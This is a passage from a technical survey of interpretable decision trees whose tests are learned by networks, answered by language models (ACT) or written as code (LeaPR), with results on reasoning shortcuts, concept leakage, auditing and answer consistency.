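For two-pair, the final rule classifies a picture as positive if two objects have the same shape and different colours. This rule is clear and covers every true example. But it omits the requirement that another pair match in both shape and colour, so it also accepts a picture with two differently coloured triangles and two differently coloured circles, which isn't a two-pair.

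The naming step also changes the rule. Gao and colleagues discuss two placeholders, which the language model described as "same shape (triangle) with different colors" and "same shape (circle) with different colors". Merging these into "same shape and different color" produces a rule that also applies to squares, which neither description mentions. The merged rule is therefore a generalisation of what the network learned, and its fidelity needs checking. Three language models gave the same descriptions of the placeholders, which suggests that the images in each cluster share an obvious property, but this doesn't show that the merged rule classifies pictures as the network does.

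γILP could not fully learn longer rules within the time limit. On a task with pictures of digits, it had to learn that a number is divisible by three if the number three places earlier is also divisible by three. That rule needs four variables to link the numbers in a chain, and the corresponding rule for five needs six. γILP found only incomplete rules for both, while the language model GPT-5 found complete ones from the same kind of data.

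## When a learned test does not mean what its label says

Gao and colleagues named their tests after training. More often, a designer chooses the names first, and a network called a concept predictor must learn the concepts they refer to. A tree uses the network's outputs, such as "face card" or "black wings", as its tests. The names can mislead readers in two ways. In a reasoning shortcut, the network learns the wrong concepts but the final answers are still right. In concept leakage, an output carries information about the class beyond the concept in its name.

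### Swapping face cards and other cards

Suppose a play of two cards is legal if exactly one is a face card. The rule is "Attr1 differs from Attr2", where each attribute is a 1 or a 0 that a network assigns to a card. The designer expects 1 to mean "face card", but the network learns only from whether each play was legal, without labels showing which cards are face cards.

| First card | Second card | Intended outputs | Swapped outputs | Legal? |
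|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Face | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | No |
| Face | Other | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Yes |
| Other | Face | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | Yes |
| Other | Other | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | No |

A network that swaps the two values gets every play right. More training examples won't help, because the table already covers every combination. Möller and colleagues' trees had average F1 scores of about 0.75 on a rule about alternating faces, but even with a perfect score, we couldn't tell which value stood for a face card. If another tree reused the swapped network to test whether the first card is a face card, every answer would be wrong.

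*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces such shortcuts to symmetries, which are ways to swap concepts while still satisfying every constraint. A small change to a rule can remove a symmetry. For example, if the rule required an odd number of face cards in a three-card play, swapping "face" and "non-face" would reverse every answer, so the labels would rule out the swap.

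### Counting the wrong solutions

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a reasoning shortcut as a concept predictor that fits the training labels as well as possible but whose concepts don't match the true ones. Let $g$ be the true concepts of a case, $\alpha(g)$ the concepts the network outputs, and $\beta$ the rule that turns concepts into a label. The network gets every training case right if

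$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}$$

It is a shortcut if, in addition, $\alpha(g) \neq g$ for at least one $g$.

If the network looks at the whole case at once, it can replace any combination of concepts with any other that has the same label. When the data include every combination, and $n_y$ of them lead to label $y$, the number of solutions is

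$$\prod_y n_y^{\,n_y}$$

For the card rule, two combinations are legal and two are not, which gives 2² × 2² = 16 solutions, 15 of them shortcuts. If one network must judge each card separately, only the intended solution and the one that swaps the two card labels remain.

For the task of deciding whether three bits contain an odd number of 1s, the formula gives 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 solutions. For a dataset of driving scenes, the count has more than 900 digits.

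These shortcuts also occur in practice. Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of neurosymbolic model until they had 30 nearly perfect ones of each kind. On the three-bit task, all of them learned shortcuts. On a task of adding two handwritten digits, 83% to 100% did. When a single network processed each bit or digit separately, the models learned no shortcuts on either task.

Processing each digit separately doesn't ensure that a network reads the digits correctly if the training data leave out some combinations. In another version of the addition task, the even digits appear only in the sums 0+6, 2+8, 4+6 and 4+8, and the odd digits in four similar sums. A network could read 0 as 1, 2 as 3, 4 as 5, 6 as 5 and 8 as 7, and still get all four even sums right. Marconato and colleagues count 7 × 7 = 49 ways to read the digits that give the right sums, but solving their equations gives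 6 × 6 = 36.

### Which remedies worked

The table shows the F1 scores on this task. Each cell gives the score for the sums, followed by the score for the digits, both out of 100.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Reconstruct the picture from the concepts | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| Entropy term | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
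| Human labels for 4 and 9 | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Entropy term and labels | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| All three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

Without a remedy, models that got almost every sum right recognised almost no digits correctly. This result is directly relevant to neurosymbolic trees because NeuID3 uses DeepProbLog to train its tests.

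The entropy term encourages a model to use all ten digits equally often. In theory, labels for 4 and 9 should be enough, because the equations determine the other even digits from 4 and the other odd digits from 9. But training usually failed to find the correct solution from the labels alone.

Training on several tasks worked better. In a smaller experiment, the models saw only the pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3). A network that reads 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4 gets all three sums right, but it gets the product of 0 and 2 wrong because it computes 1 × 1. Models trained on sums alone had digit scores of about zero, while all three kinds of model scored at least 98 when trained on both sums and products. The card network could likewise learn from a second rule that treats face cards and other cards differently.

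An ensemble, a group of separately trained networks, can reveal the ambiguity even if it can't resolve it. Suppose ten networks learn the card rule and five of them learn the swap. Each one is confident and right about every play, but their average output for a face card is 0.5, so an auditor can see that the labels don't determine what the test means. The auditor would see no disagreement if all ten learned the same solution, so training has to encourage the networks to differ. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to reasoning shortcuts, argues that knowing about the ambiguity also helps with fixing the shortcuts. It includes an impossibility result about bounding the risk of a shortcut, so designers can't expect a general guarantee.

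Marconato and colleagues also tested DeepProbLog on the driving scenes, where the model predicts actions such as "stop" from 21 concepts such as "red light". It scored 71.4 on actions but only 39.4 on concepts. Human concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2. Marconato and colleagues illustrate the danger with a car that stops for pedestrians and red lights. The car can pass every test while classifying pedestrians as red lights, because it stops for both. An ambulance that reuses the same concepts, but is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, may then also ignore pedestrians.

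### How a probability can carry the class

Concept leakage can occur even when people have labelled every concept. It mainly affects concept bottleneck models, which predict a set of named concepts and then predict the class from those concepts alone. The second step can use a decision tree.

Suppose two bird species both have black wings. A network gives "black wings" a probability of about 0.62 for pictures of the first species and 0.71 for the second. Both numbers mean "probably yes", but a tree can separate the species by testing whether the probability is above 0.65. The printed rule is about wings, while the difference between the two numbers may come from the beak. If the network passes on only a yes or no, both species get "yes" and the tree can't use this test to separate them. Models that pass on probabilities are called soft, and those that pass on yes/no answers are called hard.

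In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to detect two concepts in handwritten digits, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on data that contained no 4s or 5s. The correct answer to both was always "no", so the correct answers could not help tell odd digits from even ones. But a second network given only the first network's two probabilities told them apart with 69% accuracy, where guessing would get 50%. The first network had no information about odd and even digits during training. Its probabilities still helped because each one depends on how far the picture is from the network's boundary between "yes" and "no", and that distance varies with the picture's other features.

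Leakage can also make up for a missing concept. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the class depended on whether at least two of three independent concepts were true, but the model had outputs for only two of them. Someone who knew only the true values of those two could reach an AUC of at most 0.875, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means ranking every positive case above every negative one. The model reached 0.999, so its two outputs must have carried information about the third concept.

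Hard concepts greatly reduce leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that with deliberately uninformative concepts, soft models were still highly accurate, while the accuracy of hard models fell to about 50%, as it should. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts can together reveal a lot about a picture, because each answer slightly narrows down what the picture could be.

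Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the effect using 112 concepts and photographs of 200 bird species. Three of their soft models learned to predict concepts and species together, each trained with a different weight on concept accuracy.

| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, concept weight 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
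| Soft, concept weight 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, concept weight 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, predicting concepts one after another | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The third row is the clearest evidence of leakage, because that model almost never got all the concepts right but identified the species as well as the best hard model. The gap between 48% and 68% is less informative, because a soft model whose concept predictor learned without species labels also scored 48.1%, and the hard model trained for more than twice as many rounds.

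Havasi and colleagues then replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, a step called an intervention. This improved the hard models but worsened the soft models that had learned from species labels through the concept probabilities, because the correction erased the information their predictions relied on.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes leakage as a form of shortcut learning that occurs when the concepts don't contain everything needed to predict the class. Missing information can't be the only cause, since the concept sets in this experiment were complete. Havasi and colleagues also blame predictors that treat each concept separately, because they can't represent, for example, that fur and scales rarely occur together. The predictor in the last row of the table bases each prediction partly on the earlier ones.

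### Using a tree to find the leak

One could look for leakage by training one tree on yes/no concepts and another on probabilities, but the two may split the data so differently that a reader can't compare them. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, solve this by growing the second tree from the leaves of the first:

1. Train a concept predictor on human labels, and separately train a tree that predicts the class from the true yes/no concepts. Set a minimum number of training cases for each leaf.
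2. Calibrate the predictor, so that about 70% of the cases given a probability of 0.7 really have the concept.
3. Take the training cases at one leaf. For the concepts tested on the path to it, replace the yes/no values with the predicted probabilities. Leave the other concepts as they are.
4. Try to grow a small tree from that leaf, with the same minimum leaf size.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every leaf, and attach any small trees to the original.

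The first tree had already stopped splitting at each leaf, so any new split must use something the probabilities contain and the yes/no values don't. The split's information gain is an estimate of the leakage, in bits. Formally, it approximates

$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c)$$

where $y$ is the class, $c$ the yes/no concepts, $\hat c$ the probabilities and $H$ the remaining uncertainty.

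Ragkousis and Parbhoo tested this on three datasets. The first contains handwritten digits, with concepts such as "large length" and "small thickness". The second has the 200 bird species but only 45 of the 112 concepts, to imitate an incomplete set of concepts. The third has intensive-care records, where 18 concepts describe how badly six organ systems are failing and the task is to predict whether the patient survives.

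| Model | Digits | Birds | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tree | 47.2% | 46.5% | 81.7% |
| Hard tree with leaky extensions | 49.6% | 47.4% | 82.1% |
| Tree using probabilities throughout | 48.4% | 55.6% | 83.1% |
| Hard tree with extensions from a jointly trained predictor | 83.2% | 56.6% | 82.6% |
| Opaque network | 99.99% | 84.4% | 92.7% |

The fourth row takes its probabilities from a predictor that learned concepts and classes together. On digits, this raised class accuracy by 36 percentage points over the hard tree, while concept accuracy fell from 89.9% to 83.4%. Most of the improvement therefore came from information that the concepts' names don't describe.

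The method can also show where the leakage occurs. In a smaller version of the digit task, with only 6s, 8s and 9s, the hard tree had 15 paths. The calibrated probabilities extended three of them:

| Path | Hard tree | With extension | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44.8% | 45.8% | 0.054 and 0.006 bits (two splits) |
| 7 | 37.4% | 41.7% | 0.111 bits |
| 14 | 44.9% | 57.7% | 0.230 bits |

An auditor could trust that the other 12 paths use only yes/no answers and concentrate on "large length", the concept behind the split on path 14. With the jointly trained predictor, leakage affected six paths and reached 0.968 bits on path 14, with 80.7% accuracy.

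A leak doesn't prove that the label is wrong. In the bird data, the hard tree could not separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The extension separated them by testing whether the probability of a solid breast pattern was above 70%. Red-headed woodpeckers have plain white breasts, while red-bellied ones often have orange spots. The human labels missed this difference because they record a majority verdict for each species. The formula counts this as leakage, but the probability seems to have described the breast more accurately than the labels did.

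A much stranger rule, from an intensive-care tree, predicted a higher chance of survival when the estimated probability of severe kidney failure was above 90%. Ragkousis and Parbhoo take this as a sign of noisy concept labels. The rule could also be due to chance, since it appeared only when leaves could contain as few as 30 patients. With a minimum of 50, they found no leakage. The bird trees allowed leaves with a single picture, and a threshold on a probability can separate almost any two pictures, so some of the gain measured on birds may not carry over to new pictures.

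The trees have one clear advantage over the logical formulas that Ragkousis and Parbhoo extracted from another model, Entropy-Net. A tree's paths always match its predictions, while the formulas matched Entropy-Net's only 47% to 78% of the time. But size is a problem. The full digit tree grew from 147 nodes to 2,455 when the minimum leaf size fell from 150 to 5.

### How much good concept labels help

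Good concept labels largely prevent reasoning shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues prove that if the training data contain every combination of concepts, with a correct label for each concept, only the intended solution remains. But such labels are expensive and often imperfect. In the driving data, many scenes lacked the correct labels for the concepts behind "turn left", and concept supervision failed to fix the problem for that action.

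Good labels do less to prevent leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues' labels for "is a 4" and "is a 5" were all correct, but the probabilities still leaked information.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful because real concept sets are nearly always incomplete. One model in the paper classified birds from 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed outputs, and was penalized during training for wrong answers when it received the true concept values. It was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for a model restricted to the named concepts, and it predicted the concepts about as well. It also responded to interventions. On average, 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted inputs for each species matched those of the restricted model. The average overlap was 4.5 between two restricted models trained from different starting points,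 and 2.0 between the restricted model and a model trained without the penalty.

This is good evidence that leakage doesn't have to ruin interventions, and a user who mainly wants accuracy has reason to prefer the leaky model. But Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that with an incomplete concept set, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. That doesn't apply to a hard tree, because its concepts fully determine its prediction even if they aren't enough to identify the bird. A person auditing for a forbidden attribute would learn little from the five largest weights if the attribute could be among 500 unnamed outputs. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may cause failures on shifted data and make spurious correlations easier to exploit.

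### Checking a tree test by test

An auditor can start by comparing each learned test with human labels on cases that reach its node. A test can be accurate overall and still fail often at its node. Suppose a test is right on 970 of 1,000 pictures, but only 40 of those pictures reach the node that uses it. If 20 of the 30 mistakes are among those 40, the test is wrong on half the pictures at its node. If a test matches the human labels on all 60 randomly chosen cases at its node, its error rate there is probably below 5%. Checking a tree with 11 learned tests this way would take about 660 labels. For the card rule, a swapped test would contradict the human label on every card, so the auditor could fix the problem by correcting the test's name.

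The auditor can next correct one answer at a time. Suppose both cards are face cards and the network has swapped the meanings of 0 and 1. It gives 0 and 0, and the rule correctly rejects the play. Correcting only the first output gives 1 and 0, and the rule wrongly accepts the play. Correcting both gives 1 and 1, which hides the fault again. To check for leakage, the auditor can replace a probability such as 0.62 with 1 when a person agrees that the wings are black. If the predicted species changes, the tree was using the exact number and not just the answer "yes".

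The auditor should also test the tree on data that break the patterns of the training set. The network that reads 0 as 1 and 2 as 3 gets all its training sums right but answers 4 for 0+2. New photographs can reveal that a test relies on backgrounds or on image compression, which also affected the similarity scores of prototype models. A network that consistently swaps face cards and other cards would pass this check on any new deck, as long as the rule stayed the same. To catch the swap, the auditor has to look at the network's answers for individual cards or use those answers in a different rule.

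## Trees whose questions are answered by a language model

A language model can answer questions about a text without special training, so a tree can use plain English questions as its tests, such as "Does this patient cough up blood?" The card networks, by contrast, had to learn what a face card looks like, and an auditor then had to work out what their outputs meant. Each question is also part of the language model's input, whereas the names in Wan and colleagues' image trees played no part in the computation. A reader therefore knows exactly which question the model received, but not whether it answered correctly or would give the same answer again.

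### Earlier combinations of trees and language models

Some methods use a language model only to build the tree. In *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training*, Singh, Askari and colleagues (2022) used one to expand the features available to a decision tree. The finished tree makes predictions without the language model, so its tests stay symbolic. *Talking Trees* (2025) gives a language model tools for adding, inspecting and pruning branches, but the tests are still thresholds on the columns of a data table.

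*Tree Prompting* (Morris, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses the language model to run the test at each node. In the main version, each test shows the model a few labelled examples followed by the new text, and the model's reply determines the branch. With a small Llama 2 model, a single tree averaged 84.8% accuracy over 13 tasks and needed 6.6 replies per text, while a single prompt with examples averaged 73.1%. The tests in this version are sets of examples rather than questions, and Morris and colleagues accept that it is hard to interpret. They also tried prompts that people can read. In one tree that sorts tweets by emotion, the first question is whether the emotion is love, and a later question is about anger.

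### Writing and rewriting a question

The Agentic Classification Tree, or ACT, finds its own questions. Grari, Arni and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, compare candidate questions by Gini impurity, which CART also uses and which does the same job as entropy in ID3. If the classes at a node have shares $p_k$, the impurity is

$$G = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

This is the chance that two cases drawn at random from the node, with replacement, belong to different classes. It is 0 if all the cases belong to one class and 0.5 if two classes are evenly split.

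Suppose 300 of 600 patients have tuberculosis. The answer to a question is "yes" for 200 patients, 160 of whom have the disease, and "no" for 400, 140 of whom have it. The "yes" branch has an impurity of 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32, and the "no" branch has 1 − (0.35² + 0.65²) = 0.455. The average impurity, weighted by branch size, is 0.41, down from 0.5 before the split.

To find a good question for a node, ACT goes through these steps:

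1. Start with a question that gives nothing away about the task: does this example belong to the positive class?
2. Have the language model answer it for every training case at the node, and calculate the impurity of the split.
3. In each branch, show the model up to 50 cases where the answer matched the true class and up to 50 where it didn't. Ask what distinguishes the two groups.
4. Pass this feedback to TextGrad, a program that uses a language model to criticise a prompt and then rewrite it.
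5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, and keep the question with the lowest impurity.

The rewriting instructions require a clear yes/no question with at most two uses of "and" or "or". With 600 training cases, twenty versions of the root question need about 12,000 answers.

Grari and colleagues print one example from the tuberculosis task:

| Version | Question, shortened | Gini impurity |
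|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does it belong to the positive class? | 0.495 |
| 1 | Are there severe symptoms such as coughing blood, weight loss or high fever? | 0.470 |
| 2 | Is there evidence of coughing up blood? | 0.468 |

In the first round, the model found that many of the correct "yes" cases involved coughing blood, weight loss or other severe symptoms, while the incorrect ones involved milder complaints such as itchy eyes, so it proposed a question about severe symptoms. After the next round, it dropped fever and weight loss as not specific enough, leaving only coughing blood.

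The last revision made the question much easier to check but hardly changed the impurity. If each question split the patients in half, these impurities would mean sorting about 55%, 62% and 63% of them correctly. An impurity of 0.468 could also mean that only 36 of 600 patients got a "yes" and all of them had tuberculosis. The other 564 would still be almost evenly mixed, and the tree would need more questions to separate them.

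### Accuracy

Grari and colleagues tested ACT with four small language models on five tasks: telling tuberculosis from allergic sinusitis, detecting spam, detecting prompts meant to get around a chatbot's safety rules (jailbreaks), predicting which bank customers will leave, and judging whether film reviews are positive. The table compares ACT with an ordinary CART tree and with RuleFit, which combines many if-then rules. Both use word scores, which are high for words that are frequent in one text but rare in the others. The table also includes BERT, an opaque network trained separately for each task.

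| Task | ACT, average of four models | ACT, GPT-4.1 mini | CART on word scores | RuleFit | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 72.8% | 82.3% | 78.8% | 80.2% | 90.3% |
| Spam | 99.0% | 99.5% | 92.7% | 97.0% | 99.5% |
| Jailbreaks | 93.4% | 98.8% | 92.8% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| Bank customers | 65.2% | 68.7% | 63.2% | 63.0% | 71.7% |
| Film reviews | 95.1% | 96.3% | 66.8% | 75.2% | 90.2% |

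The ACT trees have three or four levels. The figures are for the best-performing settings on each task, so they are optimistic for both ACT and CART.

ACT's advantage was clearest on film reviews, where a word can mean opposite things depending on negation or irony. On the other four tasks, RuleFit averaged about 84% accuracy and ACT about 83%. Over all five tasks, ACT was 4.7 percentage points more accurate than DSPy, a program that selects worked examples for a prompt. DSPy's prompts described the task, while ACT inferred it from the labelled cases.

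For tuberculosis, ACT's average score depends heavily on the language model. Three of the four models scored between 68% and 70%, below both word-score methods. GPT-4.1 mini classified 13 more of the 600 patients correctly than RuleFit did, which could easily be due to chance. In a further test with 1,994 training descriptions, CART reached 85.5% and a deeper ACT tree with GPT-4.1 mini reached 81.4%. On the smaller dataset, replacing GPT-4.1 mini with the full GPT-4.1 raised a three-level tree's score from 76.2% to 81.8%. Current models are much stronger than any of these, so these results are a poor guide to what ACT could achieve now.

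### What the readability figures measure

Grari and colleagues argue that ACT's questions make its paths easier to understand than tests on word scores. This is plausible, since a word-score rule might require the score for "nasal" to be at most 0.238, and some of the CART trees' tests use words such as "our" and "any". However, anyone can recalculate a word score and get the same answer. ACT gives up that certainty to get tests that make sense on their own, a property Lipton calls decomposability.

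As evidence of interpretability, Grari and colleagues report that cases in the four-level tuberculosis trees pass through about three questions on average, and that the questions are about 80 characters long. In the jailbreak trees, the average question length reaches 155 characters. These figures are useful measures of how much a person has to read, but they mainly confirm that the program followed the researchers' limits, since it had been told to keep questions simple and the depth was capped at four.

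Length also doesn't measure clarity. The starting question about "the positive class" has 87 characters, slightly more than the average finished question, but a patient would learn nothing from it. A reader also has to combine each question with all the answers above it. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) avoids this by using an unordered set of rules in English. Grari and colleagues inspected the trees but did not test them with other readers.

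They also compared the symptoms in ACT's questions with those listed by the World Health Organization, Britain's National Health Service and a review of tuberculosis diagnosis:

| Found in | Symptoms |
|---|---|
| Both | Coughing up blood, fever, weight loss, swollen lymph nodes, fatigue |
| ACT only | Shortness of breath, severe pain |
| Medical sources only | Chest pain, headache, increased sweating, loss of appetite |

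Five of ACT's seven symptoms are recognised signs of tuberculosis, and none of the seven is absurd. Grari and colleagues suggest that some symptoms, such as loss of appetite, may be missing because they don't occur in the data. However, both example patient descriptions in their paper mention loss of appetite. The symptom may instead be common in both groups, so that it doesn't help to separate them.

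That would be a sensible reason to leave it out, but it also limits what the tree can explain. The tree separates tuberculosis from allergic sinusitis, but not from diseases such as lung cancer, which can also cause weight loss and coughing blood. It was not trained to be a general guide for doctors diagnosing tuberculosis.

### Whether the answers fit the questions

The symptom list describes the questions in the tree, not how accurately the model answers them. The printed example gives some reason to doubt the answers. Version 1 of the question mentioned high fever, yet the model's feedback lists high fever among the symptoms of tuberculosis patients who had received a "no". According to the feedback, some patients with only mild complaints, such as a runny nose, had also received a "yes" to severe symptoms. The feedback could be wrong, since it too comes from a language model, but if it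 is right, the model wasn't answering the question as a person would.

Like NeuID3, ACT selects tests by how well they separate the classes, so its training doesn't correct this directly. Suppose a model tends to answer "yes" to "Is there a high fever?" whenever a patient seems seriously ill. Those wrong answers could lower the impurity, which would lead ACT to keep the question. Asking the model for its reason might not help, since Zhong and colleagues showed that a model can give one reason while following a different rule.

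Negative statements can also cause errors. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) tested GPT-4o mini on questions about written clinical guidelines. The model answered 56.3% of all questions correctly, but only 31.6% of those where the right answer was "no". In one case, the guideline stated that adding dry needling to physical therapy for neck pain brought no benefit, and the model answered that it did. Guidelines are harder to read than short lists of symptoms, so these results don't estimate ACT's error rate, but they do suggest including plenty of negative statements when checking a node.

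*Interpretability from the Ground Up* (2025) describes a suitable check for a system that grades students' answers. Seven people labelled 50 items in each of three subject areas without seeing the model's labels, and the researchers measured how well they agreed with one another and with the model. Grari and colleagues report the accuracy of whole trees but no comparable check of individual nodes. A full four-level tree has 15 questions to check this way.

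### Whether the answers stay the same

ACT's questions are fixed after training, but patients may describe the same symptoms in different words. An auditor may also want to reword a question to see whether the test depends on the symptom or on a particular phrase.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured the effect of rewording on 13 models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3 4B, which Grari and colleagues also used. They generated several paraphrases of each question and removed those that might have changed its meaning. The table shows how often a model's answers to one question received different grades, such as correct for one wording and incorrect for another:

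| Task | GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 18.0% | 43.1% |
| Questions that invite common misconceptions | 25.3% | 47.4% |
| School mathematics | 15.9% | 23.1% |
| Competition mathematics | 7.5% | 14.6% |

Taking the majority answer across wordings changed these models' overall accuracy by less than three percentage points, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. A tree's accuracy could likewise stay the same while the people who receive wrong decisions change. The rates may not apply to ACT, since checking whether a text mentions a fever is easier than recalling an obscure fact.

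Text labelling is closer to what the model does at a node. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 equivalent instructions for sorting questions into six types, and GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% depending on the wording. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that rearranging the clauses of an instruction shifted the results by 8 to 28 percentage points, while replacing words with synonyms made little difference.

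Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, asked seven models yes/no questions about political texts, such as whether a speech is about climate security. Each model answered each question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. GPT-OSS 20B changed its answer at least once on 11.2% of the texts where three people had agreed, and on 40.6% of those where they had disagreed. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer much less often, on 2.1% and 3.3% of these texts respectively.

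Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and definitions. When they wrote more precise rules for one question, agreement between people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the newer models also agreed better with the people, though two small older ones did worse. This suggests a conflict in ACT's design between readable questions and steady answers. "Does the patient have severe pain?" is short, but a capable model would probably give steadier answers to a longer question that defined "severe".

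Running the model without deliberate randomness makes its answers more consistent, but it doesn't guarantee identical ones. *GYROval* (2026) cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 such runs produced 80 different texts, because the computation depends slightly on which other requests the system handles at the same time. Specially designed software made all 1,000 identical. A one-word answer has fewer chances to diverge than a long text. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that this variation is negligible when a word's probability is close to 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Clear cases should therefore nearly always get the same answer, but borderline ones, which people are more likely to dispute, may not.

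Model size also affects consistency. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked small models the same multiple-choice questions ten times and typically got consistent answers to only 50–80% of them. Medium-sized models were much more consistent.

### What unstable answers do to an audit trail

An auditor who reruns a case through a symbolic tree always gets the original path. In a question tree, if each answer has a 98% chance of being the same on the second run, a path with three questions repeats 94% of the time. At 90%, it repeats only 73% of the time. A different answer at the root also leads to different questions, so the auditor can't compare the rest of the two paths question by question.

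A saved log solves part of this problem because it shows which answers led to the decision. It doesn't show whether those answers were right, and if a rerun takes a different path, the auditor still can't tell which path was wrong. The auditor also needs the exact version of the model, because if the provider replaces it, the tests change even though the printed tree stays the same.

Voting can make the answers more consistent. In Liu's experiments, taking the majority answer from ten differently worded prompts reduced the variation by about 90% and raised accuracy by about 9%, but required ten times as many model calls. An ACT tree could do the same at each node and save the votes, so that a reviewer could see whether an answer was unanimous or split six to four. A model that consistently misreads negative statements would still give the wrong answer, and a unanimous vote would make that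 answer look more reliable.

### Contesting a decision

Grari and colleagues name contestability as one of ACT's aims, meaning that people can dispute a decision by disputing the conditions it relies on. A patient whose path includes "coughing up blood: yes" can object that this never happened. This is an advantage over a word score or an opaque network. Objecting is harder when the question is about "severe" pain, because the patient and the hospital may disagree about what the word means rather than about the facts. As with any tree, correcting the answer to a redundant test won't change the decision.

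The ACT paper acknowledges that the method can still hallucinate or give inconsistent answers because it relies on a language model. It also says that transparency and contestability help only if an institution gives people a practical way to appeal, and it calls for human oversight.

Correcting an answer can also make the prediction worse. ACT labels each leaf with the majority class of the training cases that the model sent there, including any sent by mistake. If the model records a high fever for nearly everyone who seems seriously ill, the leaves below "no" will contain mostly mild cases. Correcting the answer for a seriously ill patient without a fever would move that patient to one of those leaves, where the tree might predict sinusitis. Havasi and colleagues saw a similar effect when they corrected the inputs of models that relied on leaked information. Before allowing such corrections,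 a hospital would need to have people answer the questions for a sample of training cases and check that the leaves still predict the right disease.

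## Trees whose tests are program code written by a language model

ACT needs a language model every time it classifies a case, and the model's answers can vary. The model could instead write each test once, as a short program. In *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, Poesia and Sampaio (2025) have a language model write Python functions that take a chess position, an image or a text and return a number. A tree then compares the number with a threshold. They call the resulting models LeaPR. No neural network runs at prediction time, and the same input always gives the same number. Although no person wrote the tests, they are symbolic because anyone can read the code that produces each answer.

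### Writing a new test for each leaf

D-ID3, one of their two algorithms, adapts ID3 so that it can create tests while it builds the tree:

1. Find the leaf with the largest total error on the training data. For example, a leaf with 1,000 images and 200 mistakes comes before a leaf with 50 images and 40 mistakes.
2. Show the language model the path to this leaf and some of the training cases there, with their correct outputs.
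3. Ask it for ten new functions that would help separate these cases, each with a one-line description.
4. Run the functions on training cases and discard any that crash, take too long or return something other than a finite number.
5. Split the leaf with the best function and threshold, choosing from the new functions and those proposed earlier for nodes above it.
6. Repeat, for up to 1,000 rounds in these experiments.

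In chess, the tree predicts White's chance of winning, so D-ID3 measures impurity by variance. If White's chances in four positions are 20%, 30%, 70% and 80%, the variance is 650. A function that separates the first two positions from the last two leaves a variance of 25 in each group.

The functions tend to become more specific as the tree grows. An early function adds up the value of the pieces in six lines of code. A much later one takes 51 lines to measure how close each side's pawns are to promotion, with extra weight for pawns that no enemy pawn can stop.

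The other algorithm, F2, looks for functions that are useful across the whole dataset. It trains a random forest on the functions generated so far, gives the language model some of them with their importance to the forest, and prompts it for ten more.

Both algorithms return a set of functions, which Poesia and Sampaio use to train a new random forest of 500 trees, each up to 50 levels deep.

### Chess, images and AI-written text

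For chess, they trained on 200,000 positions evaluated by Stockfish, the strongest public chess engine. Their program evaluates the position after every legal move and plays the move with the best evaluation.

| Predictor | Training positions | Error in win probability (root mean square) | Agrees with Stockfish's top move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | none | not reported | 11.4% |
| Forest on the raw board | 200,000 | 0.248 | 14.5% |
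| D-ID3 with GPT-4o mini | 200,000 | 0.156 | 17.2% |
| D-ID3 with GPT-5 mini | 200,000 | 0.160 | 33.5% |
| Neural network | 50 million | 0.161 | 30.3% |
| Neural network, more data | 500 million | not reported | 58.5% |

LeaPR matched the neural network trained on 50 million positions while using 1/250 of the data. However, the network kept improving with more data, while LeaPR's forests gained almost nothing beyond 200,000 positions.

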